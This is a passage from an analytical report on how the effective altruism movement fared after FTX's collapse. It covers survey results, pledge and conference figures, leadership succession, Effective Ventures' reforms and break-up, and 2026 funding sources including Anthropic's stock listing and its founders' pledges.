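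Most respondents still tended to trust 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy and CEA, though they trusted CEA least. They answered before *TIME* reported in March 2023 that leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried. By the end of that year, trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen further, according to Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*. In this follow-up, 41 per cent agreed that effective altruism had a "vacuum of leadership" and 22 per cent disagreed, while 46 per cent wanted more change in response to FTX than they had seen.

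FTX was only one of several complaints. Three-quarters of the 398 respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied. Of these, 22 per cent named the choice of causes as a very important reason, 20 per cent leadership, 19 per cent problems with diversity and inclusion, and 18 per cent scandals. FTX itself was a very important reason in 13 per cent of the answers.

The follow-up also asked what people had stopped doing. Thirty-one per cent had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, while 5.5 per cent had stopped going to events, 4.3 per cent had stopped working on the movement's projects and 2.5 per cent had stopped donating to them. So people were much more likely to have given up the name than any of these activities, at least among those who were still answering surveys.

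The finding about principles is weaker than it looks. The question was whether FTX had raised new concerns, so a person who had rejected longtermism years earlier could truthfully say no. And 38 per cent said the crisis had made them less likely to associate with effective altruism, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it left the community's convictions unchanged.

### People who stopped answering

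Four-fifths of the people Rethink Priorities asked to answer the FTX questions did so, about the same share as had agreed to answer optional questions before the collapse. People taking the survey therefore did not avoid the subject, but this comparison misses anyone who had left the movement and so never opened the survey.

The people missing from the surveys could change the results considerably. If a tenth of the community left between 2022 and 2024 and would have given an average rating of 4, including them would lower the 2024 average from 7.11 to about 6.8, and the apparent recovery since late 2023 would disappear. One reader of the follow-up noticed that more people gave low ratings of 3 to 5 at the end of 2023 than a year earlier, but hardly anyone gave the lowest rating, which fits such departures. The surveys could also be biased the other way, because angry people may respond in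 order to complain.

New members also raise average satisfaction. In 2024, people who had joined that year rated their satisfaction at 7.55 on average, compared with 6.25 for those who had joined before 2010. Newer members were already more satisfied in earlier surveys, so FTX did not create the gap. Still, average satisfaction would stay steady if enthusiastic new members replaced disillusioned long-standing ones.

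The number of respondents fell by 42 per cent, from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024. Some of this may be due to less promotion, since participation depends heavily on how widely organisations and local groups share the link. Neither the fall nor the stable averages reliably show how many supporters stayed.

### What students and the public had heard

Most people outside the movement knew too little about it to be put off by FTX's collapse. Rethink Priorities surveyed university students between November 2022 and February 2023 and found that most had never heard of effective altruism. Of the 233 who had, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what the term meant or where they had heard it, according to *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023), a compilation of data on the movement's activity. A survey of the American public in February and March 2023 also found low awareness,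 and about 99 per cent of those who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX. People who knew about both had a lower opinion of the movement, but there were so few of them that the size of the difference is very uncertain.

These surveys probably understate the damage, because a student can define effective altruism without volunteering a criticism of it. They also came before Bankman-Fried's trial. Google search data suggest more hostility among people who looked the movement up. Of the 19 search phrases that Google listed as most closely related to "effective altruism" in early 2022, one was clearly negative. In the summer of 2023 eight were, including "effective altruism cult". In May 2023, however, organisers of university groups rated their concern about how other students saw them at just 3.8 out of 10 on average, and the only two who mentioned FTX said it had made no difference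 so far.

### Pledges and donations

Giving What We Can's pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income provides the longest run of figures. The organisation's records include 1,231 pledges that began in 2021 and 1,520 that began in 2022. The number fell 62 per cent to 584 in 2023, then rose to 790 in 2024. The organisation's announcements give somewhat higher totals for 2023 and 2024, 600 and almost 900, probably because they use the date of signing. In 2025, 1,080 people signed, according to Klijnstra, who works there. It is aiming for about 1,500 in 2026, close to the 2022 level.

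The FTX collapse explains only part of the fall in new pledges. Giving What We Can usually ran a pledge drive around the new year but skipped it at the start of 2023, which accounts for part of the 80 per cent drop that January. Inflation was high, cryptocurrency investors had lost money, and the 2022 figure had been unusually high after the publicity for *What We Owe the Future*. But new pledges stayed about 70 per cent below the previous year's level in the months after January, and a missing pledge drive would not have reduced them for that long.

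Other figures changed direction at almost exactly the time of the collapse. The number of people donating through EA Funds each month had grown year on year in every month since the service began in 2017. That growth ended in December 2022, and by September 2023 the number was about 20 per cent lower than a year before. The movement's newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost about 153 a month until September 2023.

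These figures mostly cover new recruits. Giving What We Can's records on earlier pledgers are a better test of whether existing supporters stayed. Of the roughly 3,600 people who pledged between 2013 and 2018 and whose pledges were still active, 1,137 recorded a donation in the pledge year that began in 2020. The number fell to 1,088 for the year that began in 2021, 1,011 for 2022 and 946 for 2023, which are yearly declines of 4, 7 and 6 per cent. People were drifting away before the collapse and continued to at about the same rate afterwards.

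That is the best evidence that a group of committed supporters outlasted the scandal. Few people formally withdrew, with members ending 103 pledges in 2023 and 2024 combined, about one in 80 of those that had begun by the end of 2022. But the records are incomplete, because some pledgers give without reporting it and others have stopped without saying so. The movement has lost far more pledgers to ordinary attrition than to FTX. Only about a quarter of those who had pledged by the end of 2022 recorded a donation in 2024, and Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* concluded that pledgers drop out faster than it had previously estimated.

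Giving What We Can passed 10,000 pledgers in August 2025 and had more than 11,500 by 2026. These totals can hardly fall, because they include most people who ever signed, whether or not they give. New pledges are a better sign of health, and in 2025 there were still about 12 per cent fewer than in 2021.

### Conferences, the forum, local groups and jobs

CEA's figures show a decline after the collapse and a recovery in 2025. In October 2022, 143 per cent more people logged in to the movement's online forum than a year earlier. Forum use peaked the next month, when FTX collapsed and supporters were arguing about it, and by the summer of 2023 had fallen to roughly its level in the summer of 2022. Attendance at EA Global, the movement's main conferences, rose in London between 2022 and 2023 and fell in the San Francisco area, but changes of venue and smaller travel budgets make these comparisons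 unreliable.

After what it called two years of moderate decline, CEA set a growth target of 7.5 to 10 per cent for 2025 and reported growth of 20 to 25 per cent.

| People who | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Attended EAGx, the regional conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
| Attended EA Summits, smaller local events | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
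| Logged in to the forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| Read at least 20 forum posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |
| Clicked a link in the newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| Opened at least three listings on CEA's opportunities board | 504 | 1,273 | +153% |

The 2025 London conference drew 1,596 people and was probably the movement's largest in-person gathering ever, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). CEA tripled the number of EA Summits from three to nine, so their attendance reflects the number of events as much as demand for them. CEA spent 7 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024, but nearly all of the increase went to activities it had taken over from elsewhere, so higher spending alone does not explain the growth.

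CEA measured its success against its own targets, and some of the thresholds are low. Its broadest count grew from 47,000 people to 58,000, but a visitor could qualify by viewing three pages of an introductory website. About 40,000 people did so, and CEA redesigned that website during the year. The conference figures are more convincing because attending takes an application and a weekend. The forum did not grow, although CEA pointed out that it had halved the staff time spent on it and had stopped its decline.

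There are no continuous figures for local groups from before the collapse to after it, partly because CEA limited its main programme for university groups to new groups. In groups that CEA supports, about 650 people finished an introductory course in 2024 and about 700 in 2025. In Dutch university groups, about 291 people finished such courses in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27 per cent.

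Employers in the movement seldom publish how many people apply for their jobs. The nearest public figures are for job seekers, such as users of the opportunities board, whose number more than doubled in 2025 from a low base. 80,000 Hours, which had kept up its marketing, saw no obvious effect from FTX in the year after the collapse, perhaps because people who want career advice have little reason to care who funded the movement.

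Less information exists for 2026. The newsletter had nearly 64,000 subscribers early in the year. EA Global's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* lists five EA Summits that CEA scheduled on four continents between the end of October and mid-December, so CEA was still expanding the summits.

### Loyalty to the ideas, or a way into AI work

A supporter of effective altruism could find these results reassuring. People lost trust in leaders but kept their principles, earlier pledgers continued giving at about the same rate, and recruitment recovered once the bad publicity faded. On this account, supporters were attached to the movement's ideas, so their support could survive a scandal about one donor and the people who had vouched for him.

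A sceptic could reply that the movement recovered because artificial intelligence became the most important subject in technology. ChatGPT appeared in the same month that FTX collapsed, and effective altruism already had courses, conferences and contacts for people who wanted to work on AI safety. On this account, many of those who now attend want to enter that field and have little interest in malaria nets or moral philosophy.

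The surveys give the sceptic some support. Respondents in 2022 who prioritised longtermist causes, which include AI risk, over global poverty were more satisfied with the community and more likely to expect to stay. Sleegers and Moss found correlations of 0.25 and 0.29, so cause preferences account for roughly 6 to 8 per cent of the variation in each answer. People who favoured global poverty and mental health also reported more concern after FTX and less willingness to associate with the movement. In the 2023 follow-up, 16 per cent of those who gave reasons for dissatisfaction said too much attention to AI and the long-term future was a very important reason. Organisers of the Dutch groups, whose courses lost a quarter of their graduates, reported a lot of interest in AI safety courses instead.

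By 2024, people who gave AI risk a high priority were hardly more likely to expect to stay than those who gave it a low one. Expecting to stay was more closely associated with support for building the movement and, less strongly, for animal welfare. This would be surprising if most of the people remaining saw effective altruism as a way into AI jobs. People who prioritized AI risk did report higher satisfaction, however, so AI may have made the community more pleasant for them without being the reason they stayed.

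Donations are the clearest evidence against the sceptic, since getting an AI job doesn't require giving away a tenth of one's income. New pledges grew by 24 per cent in 2025. National fundraising organisations, which each collect donations in one country for charities that evaluators recommend, raised about 45 per cent more in the latest year covered by *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026). Effektiv Spenden, which works in German-speaking countries, raised about 40 per cent more. These donors seem attached to the idea of giving effectively, but not necessarily to the movement, since many people now promote that idea without using the movement's name.

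The growth in conference attendance and job-seeking is much harder to interpret. CEA's yearly totals do not separate people by cause, so a conference could gain 500 AI researchers, lose 300 people who work on global health, and still grow. CEA could settle much of this by checking its registration records for how many 2022 attendees came back in 2025 and finding out what they now work on. It does not seem to have published such a count.

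## Institutions after the founders stepped back

The people who ran effective altruism's conferences, pledges and career advice during the movement's growth in 2025 were not its founders. Of the four founders, only Elie Hassenfeld appears to still run an institution he set up. The performance of the others' successors is the evidence for the first of the four tests, whether the organisations run well under new leaders. It is hard to interpret because most of the organisations kept the same main donor when they changed directors.

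### Who took over

| Institution | Founder in charge | Left the top post | Who followed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky | Karnofsky in 2017; Hassenfeld stayed | Nobody yet | Independent charity |
| Open Philanthropy | Karnofsky | 2023 | Alexander Berger | Renamed Coefficient Giving |
| 80,000 Hours | Benjamin Todd | 2022 | Howie Lempel, Brenton Mayer (interim), Niel Bowerman | Independent since March 2025 |
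| Giving What We Can | Toby Ord | Early 2010s | Several directors, latterly Luke Freeman and Sjir Hoeijmakers | Independent since August 2024 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | William MacAskill | About 2017 | At least four people, latterly Max Dalton and Zachary Robinson | Growing; still inside EV early in the year |
| Effective Ventures (EV) | MacAskill, as a trustee | Off the board by October 2024 | Lempel, then Rob Gledhill (UK); Robinson (US) | Winding down |
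| Future of Humanity Institute | Nick Bostrom | Never | Nobody | Closed in April 2024 |

(The heads of GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours are those in post in 2025.)

Most of these handovers were unrelated to FTX. Karnofsky left GiveWell when Open Philanthropy separated from it, Todd handed over 80,000 Hours some months before the collapse, and MacAskill had stopped running CEA years earlier. The clearest exception is MacAskill's departure from EV's board, which he announced in 2023 while he was barred from its discussions of FTX.

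The successors mostly came from inside the movement. Berger had worked at GiveWell and shared the top job at Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky for about two years before taking it alone. Lempel and Robinson had both worked at Open Philanthropy. Bowerman had been assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute. Gledhill had run CEA's support for local groups and, according to his Effective Ventures biography, took part in the vote that chose the name "effective altruism".

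Michels would have predicted this pattern, and Tuomala and colleagues would have recommended it, since the nonprofits in their study did a little better when an insider took over and the founder moved to another job. Both could be right, because insiders may keep an organisation running smoothly while leaving power with the same people.

### Routine or the same donor

Open Philanthropy is the best example of what Weber called routinisation. Karnofsky had been the main adviser on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, so his departure could have unsettled them. They kept giving through the same organisation under his successor, Berger, who had already spent two years in the job. Their trust had passed from Karnofsky either to the office or to Berger personally, and only Berger's departure would show which.

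At CEA and 80,000 Hours it is much harder to separate the effects of good succession from those of steady funding. CEA had at least four heads in the seven years after MacAskill, and 80,000 Hours had three in about two years, partly because Effective Ventures (EV) moved Lempel to deal with the crisis. Such frequent changes of director usually harm an organisation, and a charity that had to win over thousands of small donors might not have survived them. These two had a large funder that knew the staff and kept giving. In its accounts to June 2025, EV still said its British charity depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding. The trustees were counting on "ample warning" if that donor withdrew.

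The chief executive's office still seems to carry some authority. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was looking for a chief executive in 2023, its board was open to changing the organisation's direction. Robinson got the job and decided that CEA would promote effective altruism's principles in general instead of a single cause. He has also given the opening talks at the London conferences, which MacAskill had decided to stop giving. Supporters seem to have accepted this, since CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reports that his 2025 talk was among the best received at any of its main conferences in two years.

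A willing donor was not enough to keep the Future of Humanity Institute open, because it also needed Oxford University's permission to hire. Open Philanthropy promised it more than £13 million in 2018. But the Faculty of Philosophy, which the institute belonged to, stopped it from hiring and raising money from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 with Bostrom still its director. The Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research centre with close ties to the movement, has also closed since.

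The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began within the Future of Humanity Institute but left Oxford in 2021, before the institute closed. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, joined Google DeepMind the same year. GovAI grew under his successor, Ben Garfinkel, moved into EV, and then left it. It has therefore outlasted its founder's leadership and two hosts, which none of the better-known institutions has done, though it also relied on Open Philanthropy.

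By contrast, the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to many AI safety researchers, announced in 2026 that it was closing. CEA launched a new fund for work on transformative AI, with about $1 million to start. The new fund's managers did not take over the old name. EA Funds explained that the old fund's identity was "tightly bound to the individuals running the fund". Weber's analysis applies here, because donors had trusted particular people's judgement, and that trust could not pass to whoever held the post next.

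### What EV changed after the collapse

Effective Ventures' *Announcing interim CEOs of EVF* introduced Lempel and Robinson as chief executives, and they took over decisions the boards had been making. By Robinson's count, this cut the number of people who had to agree on a matter affecting both charities from seven to two. The British charity also gave up legal control of the American one in December 2022, and the two charities wrote down how they would work together.

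By October 2024 every trustee who had been on either board when FTX collapsed had left. Robinson gave several reasons, including exhaustion, disagreement with other leaders, a misconduct case, and FTX ties that kept some trustees out of much of the work. According to the Charity Commission's *Trustees EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, the British charity's current trustees joined between May 2023 and March 2024. They include Lincoln Quirk, who co-founded the money-transfer company Sendwave; Patrick Gruban, who runs a textile company and has co-directed Effective Altruism Germany; and Eli Rose, who makes grants at Coefficient Giving.

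EV vetted new trustees much more carefully than before. Candidates declared their interests and listed any controversies that might surface. EV looked through their social media, consulted CEA's community health team, called references the candidates had not offered, and let project heads object. It gave more weight to management experience and less to philosophy. All the trustees have since changed, but sitting trustees still elect new ones. There are only three of them, and one works for the funder the charity mainly depends on.

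EV's new financial rules were meant to stop projects from spending grants before receiving them, as some had done with FTX's. The rules limit when a project can spend money and require each project to hold enough to close in an orderly way without leaving its debts to other projects. The British charity also aims to keep at least six months' costs in reserve, and had about twelve months' worth in June 2025.

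EV also adopted routine procedures for handling conflicts of interest. Each board meeting opens with a request for trustees to declare conflicts, written resolutions also require declarations, and new trustees receive training and sign a declaration. Staff must report personal relationships that affect hiring, grants or management. Robinson thought trustees might even be recusing themselves too often, which can leave very few people to make a decision on a board of three or four.

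The checks on donors are the reform most directly prompted by Bankman-Fried. EV researches anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000, a looser threshold than the $20,000 a year that CEA had reportedly set in 2021. The greater change is that EV now weighs judgements of a donor's character as well as public records. It also keeps a list of people whose money it will not take, and has led at least one project to drop a plan to approach somebody. As of October 2024, it had not returned a donation because of these checks.

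Robinson admitted that the new checks would probably not have exposed FTX. The commercial database that EV uses draws on court cases and published reports of wrongdoing, and there were none about Bankman-Fried in early 2022. Detecting the fraud would have required at least an expert audit of the company, which a charity cannot demand from its donors.

That is a fair account of the fraud, but it leaves out the complaints of 2018. Someone vetting Bankman-Fried who called two or three of the managers who had left Alameda would have heard that he lied. Under the new policy, that would count if it reached the right person. It is much more doubtful that EV would have turned down his millions on the word of former colleagues, several of whom had come to think better of him by then.

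### The break-up

In November 2023 EV's British trustees decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations, and EV announced the plan for both charities the next month. Earlier that year MacAskill had guessed that about half the projects would leave. Robinson later said that most of them wanted to. Gledhill denied that the Charity Commission had encouraged the break-up or that EV was trying to pre-empt the Commission.

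Giving What We Can said it completed its departure from Effective Ventures on 31 August 2024 and set up its own charities in Britain and the United States. GovAI left in November 2024, Forethought in February 2025, 80,000 Hours in March and Non-Trivial, which runs research programmes for teenagers, in April. EA Funds merged with CEA in July 2025 instead of becoming independent.

CEA had planned to leave EV on the same day but missed the date. In early 2026 it was the only project still in EV and aimed to leave in the first half of the year. When a reader asked why it should bother to leave when no other projects remained, CEA answered that EV's structure needs a chief executive in each country and that it wanted a structure that needs only one. In August 2026 EV's website still listed the British charity's board and chief executive, and CEA does not seem to have announced that the move is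 complete.

Closing a charity of this kind is slow. In its accounts, EV's British charity once expected to close "in 2025 or beyond", as Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* recounts, and it now expects to close in 2026 or beyond. Its income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025 as projects left. It also had to sell Wytham Abbey, which it first offered at the price it had paid in 2022. It found no buyer, wrote £8.6 million off the house's value, and sold it in November 2025 for about £6 million.

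Michels thought that officials come to value their organisation above its purpose. EV's trustees voted to close theirs, but this is only weak evidence against his view, because they were unpaid, the job was stressful, and the projects carried on under other names. EV's staff also had other jobs to go to, and nine people from its operations team moved to CEA in 2025.

### For and against decentralising

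The strongest reason for breaking up EV was that its projects shared legal risk, and a charity holding many projects' money is a more attractive target for lawsuits. The projects also wanted to take different amounts of risk. One forum user pointed out that Giving What We Can has to be cautious because it passes on other people's donations, while CEA's community health team takes legal risks whenever it acts on a complaint of misconduct. While both were part of EV, either Giving What We Can had to accept CEA's risks or CEA had to be more cautious.

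Supporters also hoped that separate organisations would be less prone to groupthink. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill worried that the views of a few early thinkers could become the movement's default, and that people who disagreed would drift away, making the founders' mistakes harder for those who remained to notice. The study of star scientists suggests that something like this happens in research. MacAskill also thought that competition between organisations would improve them, and that a central body would be a single point of failure.

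He also took the case for centralising seriously. Separate organisations duplicate work, and someone overconfident can go ahead with a project that everyone else thinks is harmful. Outsiders will treat the movement as one thing whatever its legal structure. He gave most weight to two considerations. The first was that centralising is harder than decentralising, so splitting up closes off an option. The second was that somebody has to deal with people inside the movement whose harmful behaviour affects everyone in it.

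The duplication requires more staff. CEA's operations staff grew from 5 to 16 during 2025 because it now needs its own finance, legal and personnel teams. Each new charity also needs trustees. One forum user thought a small organisation should have five and a large one up to eleven. EV had struggled to fill seven seats, and at those sizes a movement of many organisations would have several hundred to fill.

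Handling bad actors may also have become harder. Nobody could ever expel a person from effective altruism, but an event organiser could exclude them, a grantmaker could turn them down, and both could warn others. EV's list of unacceptable donors covered all its projects. Now each charity keeps its own list or none, so a donor refused by one can try another. Robinson expected independent charities to find such decisions easier because each could set its own standard. That is true, but it also means a warning can fail to reach other charities. By one forecaster's account, several people each knew some of the facts about FTX in 2022, but nobody had put them together.

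MacAskill favoured decentralising, mainly because he saw no practical way to centralise further. He added that he would be interested to see a new director of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) try taking on more of the leadership, if they wanted to and could win the legitimacy for it. That is roughly what happened. He had also floated renaming CEA or dissolving it into separate projects, and Robinson rejected both ideas. CEA's *Stewardship* strategy commits it to operating as one organisation and working for the whole movement. CEA had once denied wanting control over the community, but by early 2026 it was assuming that the community's trajectory depends on CEA.

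The merger of EA Funds with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) involved a similar trade-off. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, and CEA's leaders acknowledged that the merger could make it harder for CEA's competitors to get money. They also accepted that fund managers inside CEA might favour its interests, and that nobody could fully correct this bias. They thought the added stability was worth these risks because running a grantmaker in several countries is difficult and EA Funds might not have survived alone. Each fund's money remains restricted to that fund and cannot pay for CEA's own running costs.

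The break-up spread legal liability much more widely than it spread influence. When 80,000 Hours became independent, its new board members included the chief operating officers of CEA and Longview Philanthropy; EV's general counsel, who was about to join CEA; and an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who used to work at 80,000 Hours. Others had more distant ties, including an official at Britain's AI Security Institute. A lawsuit against CEA no longer puts 80,000 Hours' money at risk, but the same circle of people could still persuade both organisations to make the same mistake.

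### What became of the critics' proposals

Many of the reforms EV adopted resemble ones critics had already asked for. Carla Zoe Cremer, who had written a critique of research on existential risk with Luke Kemp, has said she gave MacAskill a list of proposals in 2022, before the collapse. In January 2023, about ten anonymous supporters published "Doing EA Better", a long forum post that repeated some of her ideas and added others. No institution seems to have answered either list point by point, so the scoring below is based on what the institutions did.

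| Proposal | Source | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | Cremer | Adopted at EV |
| Report conflicts of interest in grantmaking in detail | Cremer | Partly adopted; reported internally, seldom published |
| List funding sources on every institution's website | Cremer | Partly adopted; accounts name the main funder |
| Halve reliance on effective altruist funders within five years | Cremer | Accepted as an aim in weaker form, and far off |
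| Make funding decisions collectively, starting with small trials | Cremer, "Doing EA Better" | Refused in practice, apart from small votes |
| Give some grants by lottery among credible applicants | "Doing EA Better" | Not adopted |
| Value outside expertise above agreement with the movement | "Doing EA Better" | Partly adopted |
| Have large donors put much of their wealth in trusts the movement controls | "Doing EA Better" | Not adopted |

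EV's whistleblowing policy is the most straightforward success. It gave staff several people to approach, including some less involved in the movement, and a way to write anonymously to the boards. British staff could also get independent advice. EV would not promise complete confidentiality, because an investigation might have to reveal who complained. However, the policy covered only EV's own employees, and most of the people who had complained about Bankman-Fried in 2018 worked for him.

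Robinson partly agreed with the critics about expertise, whether they persuaded him or he had reached the same view himself. He wrote that effective altruist organisations often overvalue intelligence and shared beliefs and undervalue experience, especially in law and finance. CEA's new director of EA Funds came from Innovations for Poverty Action, an established development research organisation. But a colleague who also favoured hiring outsiders reviewed the major problems EV had faced and found that outside experts had handled some better and about as many worse. The result is more credible because the colleague had begun the review to support the case for outsiders, and another commenter's similar exercise also gave mixed results. Robinson replied that he still wanted expertise to count for more, because EV and many similar organisations had leaned too far the other way.

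The institutions and their critics disagree most about collective control over money. The movement's forum has held yearly votes on how to divide a small pot of donations, which is close to the kind of trial Cremer suggested, but no major funder has followed with a large sum. The institutions' main reason is practical. A vote needs a list of voters, and MacAskill argued that a membership system would be extremely hard to introduce even if people wanted one, since nobody can stop a non-member from using the name. Effective Altruism Norway has members who elect its board, so a membership system is possible on a small scale. Donors also have a simpler reason to keep control, since the money is theirs.

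Another forum user proposed that nobody should hold a leadership or board post in more than one organisation. This would have prevented MacAskill and Beckstead from serving EV and FTX's foundation at once. It would also rule out half of 80,000 Hours' new trustees, and replacements would be hard to find because few candidates are willing. The organisations chose disclosure instead. Overall, they adopted the proposals that made existing leaders behave better, but not those that would have given others the power to overrule them.

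### What the founders do now

MacAskill is a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for very fast progress in AI. He used to direct it when it was an EV project. He has stayed out of formal posts in the movement's central organisations. In 2023 he said he would spend some time finding new donors and helping other people become public advocates. The former founders in Tuomala and colleagues' study did best at limited tasks, including raising money.

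He still tries to set the movement's direction by argument. In October 2025 he argued on the forum that effective altruism should adopt the mission of making the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence go well, rather than become a legacy movement for older causes or dissolve into AI safety. Besides preventing AI from escaping control, this would include work on the moral status of AI systems, the character that companies give them, the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, and the governance of space. He would keep the existing work on poverty, animals and pandemics, but thought that more people entering the neglected areas of the AI transition would be among the movement's biggest wins.

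CEA's leaders have agreed with some of this without adopting it as their strategy. Robinson told AFP in November 2026 that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026). He said AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but global health still gets much more money. The two men differ in degree, and nobody seems to regard this as a quarrel, but the organisation's head can now set its priorities without the founder's consent.

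Ord moved to an Oxford research programme on AI governance after the Future of Humanity Institute closed, and writes mainly about AI. Karnofsky has moved furthest from his old role. He stopped running Open Philanthropy in 2023, left it in 2024 and in early 2025 joined Anthropic, where he has worked on its safety policies. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He no longer advises on Moskovitz and Tuna's grants, and instead helps decide how a leading AI company handles the risks those grants were meant to reduce. Hassenfeld's influence has always been narrower and has changed least.

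Outsiders have been slower to accept that the founders stepped back. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump's administration attacked the movement for its warnings about AI, and a White House memo accused it of putting shrimp before families. Robinson and Hoeijmakers answered as heads of their organisations. Peter Singer, who holds no office in the movement, also replied. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, defended "the movement I helped to launch 15 years ago" and said the Oxford students he had met were not trying to start a movement.

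AFP reported that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, and Hoeijmakers said this was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". AFP still named Karnofsky as a leading proponent and ran a photograph of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who distances himself from the movement. Freeman's star system was evidently still operating. CEA has tried to give reporters other people to quote by building a communications team and a network of spokespeople. It wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three, partly because some candidates were nervous about the movement's reputation.

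## Where the money comes from in 2026 and how AI safety depends on it

The movement's institutions got through their changes of director partly because Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna kept funding them. The couple are still the movement's largest donors and are giving faster than before. Other major donors may soon join them. The founders and staff of Anthropic, an AI company in which FTX once held a stake, have promised to give away shares worth far more than effective altruism has spent in its history. Those shares began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026, but most of the promised money is unavailable until 2027.

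### Who pays now

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its biggest recent increase is for global health. It had cut its yearly support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million, but in July it raised the 2026 figure to $1 billion. On 30 November it promised another $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's usual grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

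Grants for AI safety have also grown. Redwood Research received $10.7 million in 2022 and now runs on a grant of $36 million, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. There does not seem to be a 2026 total for the whole field to compare with the roughly $100 million that philanthropists gave in 2022, so it is unclear precisely how much the field's dependence on one donor has changed. But *The New York Times* still described Moskovitz as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits in November 2026, in an article quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

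| Funder | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Over $650 million for all causes | $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations alone |
| FTX Future Fund | About $160 million committed, some of it never paid | Gone |
| Anthropic's founders, staff and company fund | Shares in a young private company | Pledges worth well over $100 billion, mostly unsellable until 2027 |
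| OpenAI's nonprofit parent | Controlled OpenAI | Also holds a 26 per cent stake, worth about $130 billion |
| Lightcone Commons, a platform for pooling donors | Did not exist | First round expected to be about $20 million |

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund remains the best-known independent source of AI safety money. It and a smaller programme, Lightspeed Grants, have together given out more than $100 million using the same grantmaking software.

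Governments now fund AI safety too. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, at least as much as all philanthropic funding for AI safety the year before. A government institute's budget does not rise and fall with the stock market, but ministers can cut it, and it mostly pays for the government's own research and testing.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is potentially larger than any of these. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor put its stake at about $130 billion and said it would gain more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. The foundation is not an effective altruist donor, and its wealth depends on OpenAI doing well.

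The larger gifts also make GiveWell more dependent on Good Ventures. In 2022 Good Ventures supplied a little over half of GiveWell's total, and other donors gave about $300 million. If the others still give that much, a payment of $1 billion from Good Ventures would raise its share to about three-quarters. GiveWell may still have many other donors, but it would have to shrink considerably if it relied on them alone.

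Reid says that Good Ventures is hurrying because it expects itself and others to give much more to global health in the next few years. It wants to fund the best opportunities now, while they are cheap, and to give charities time to hire and plan before the larger sums arrive. MacAskill similarly urged the movement in May 2022 to prepare for a large increase in funding. This time the donor is paying for the preparation, which is an improvement, but charities that hire in expectation of more money will still have to dismiss people if it does not arrive.

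GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing cautiously for donations from Anthropic's staff. Recipients need a mobile phone, so it has raised money to stock phones costing about $15 each. The phones will be useful however much the staff give.

### The listing and the pledges

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the securities regulator on 26 October. Companies must file this description of their finances, owners and risks before selling shares to the public in the United States. On 18 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale brought in $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market listing, and at that price the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026).

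Anthropic intends to spend the money raised on computing and other business costs, and none of it is for charity. The charitable money is in shares that its founders, staff and a company fund already own.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price and about $118 billion on 23 November. The registration statement describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. The money need not go to effective altruist causes. At least one founder plans to give soon to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for American children, according to the Treasury secretary.

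Anthropic itself has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the total, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent that Anthropic's value rises above a set baseline. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic has ruled out using these shares for lobbying or political giving. The company has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. It expects much of its AI safety research to stay in-house, so the fund may do little for independent safety groups.

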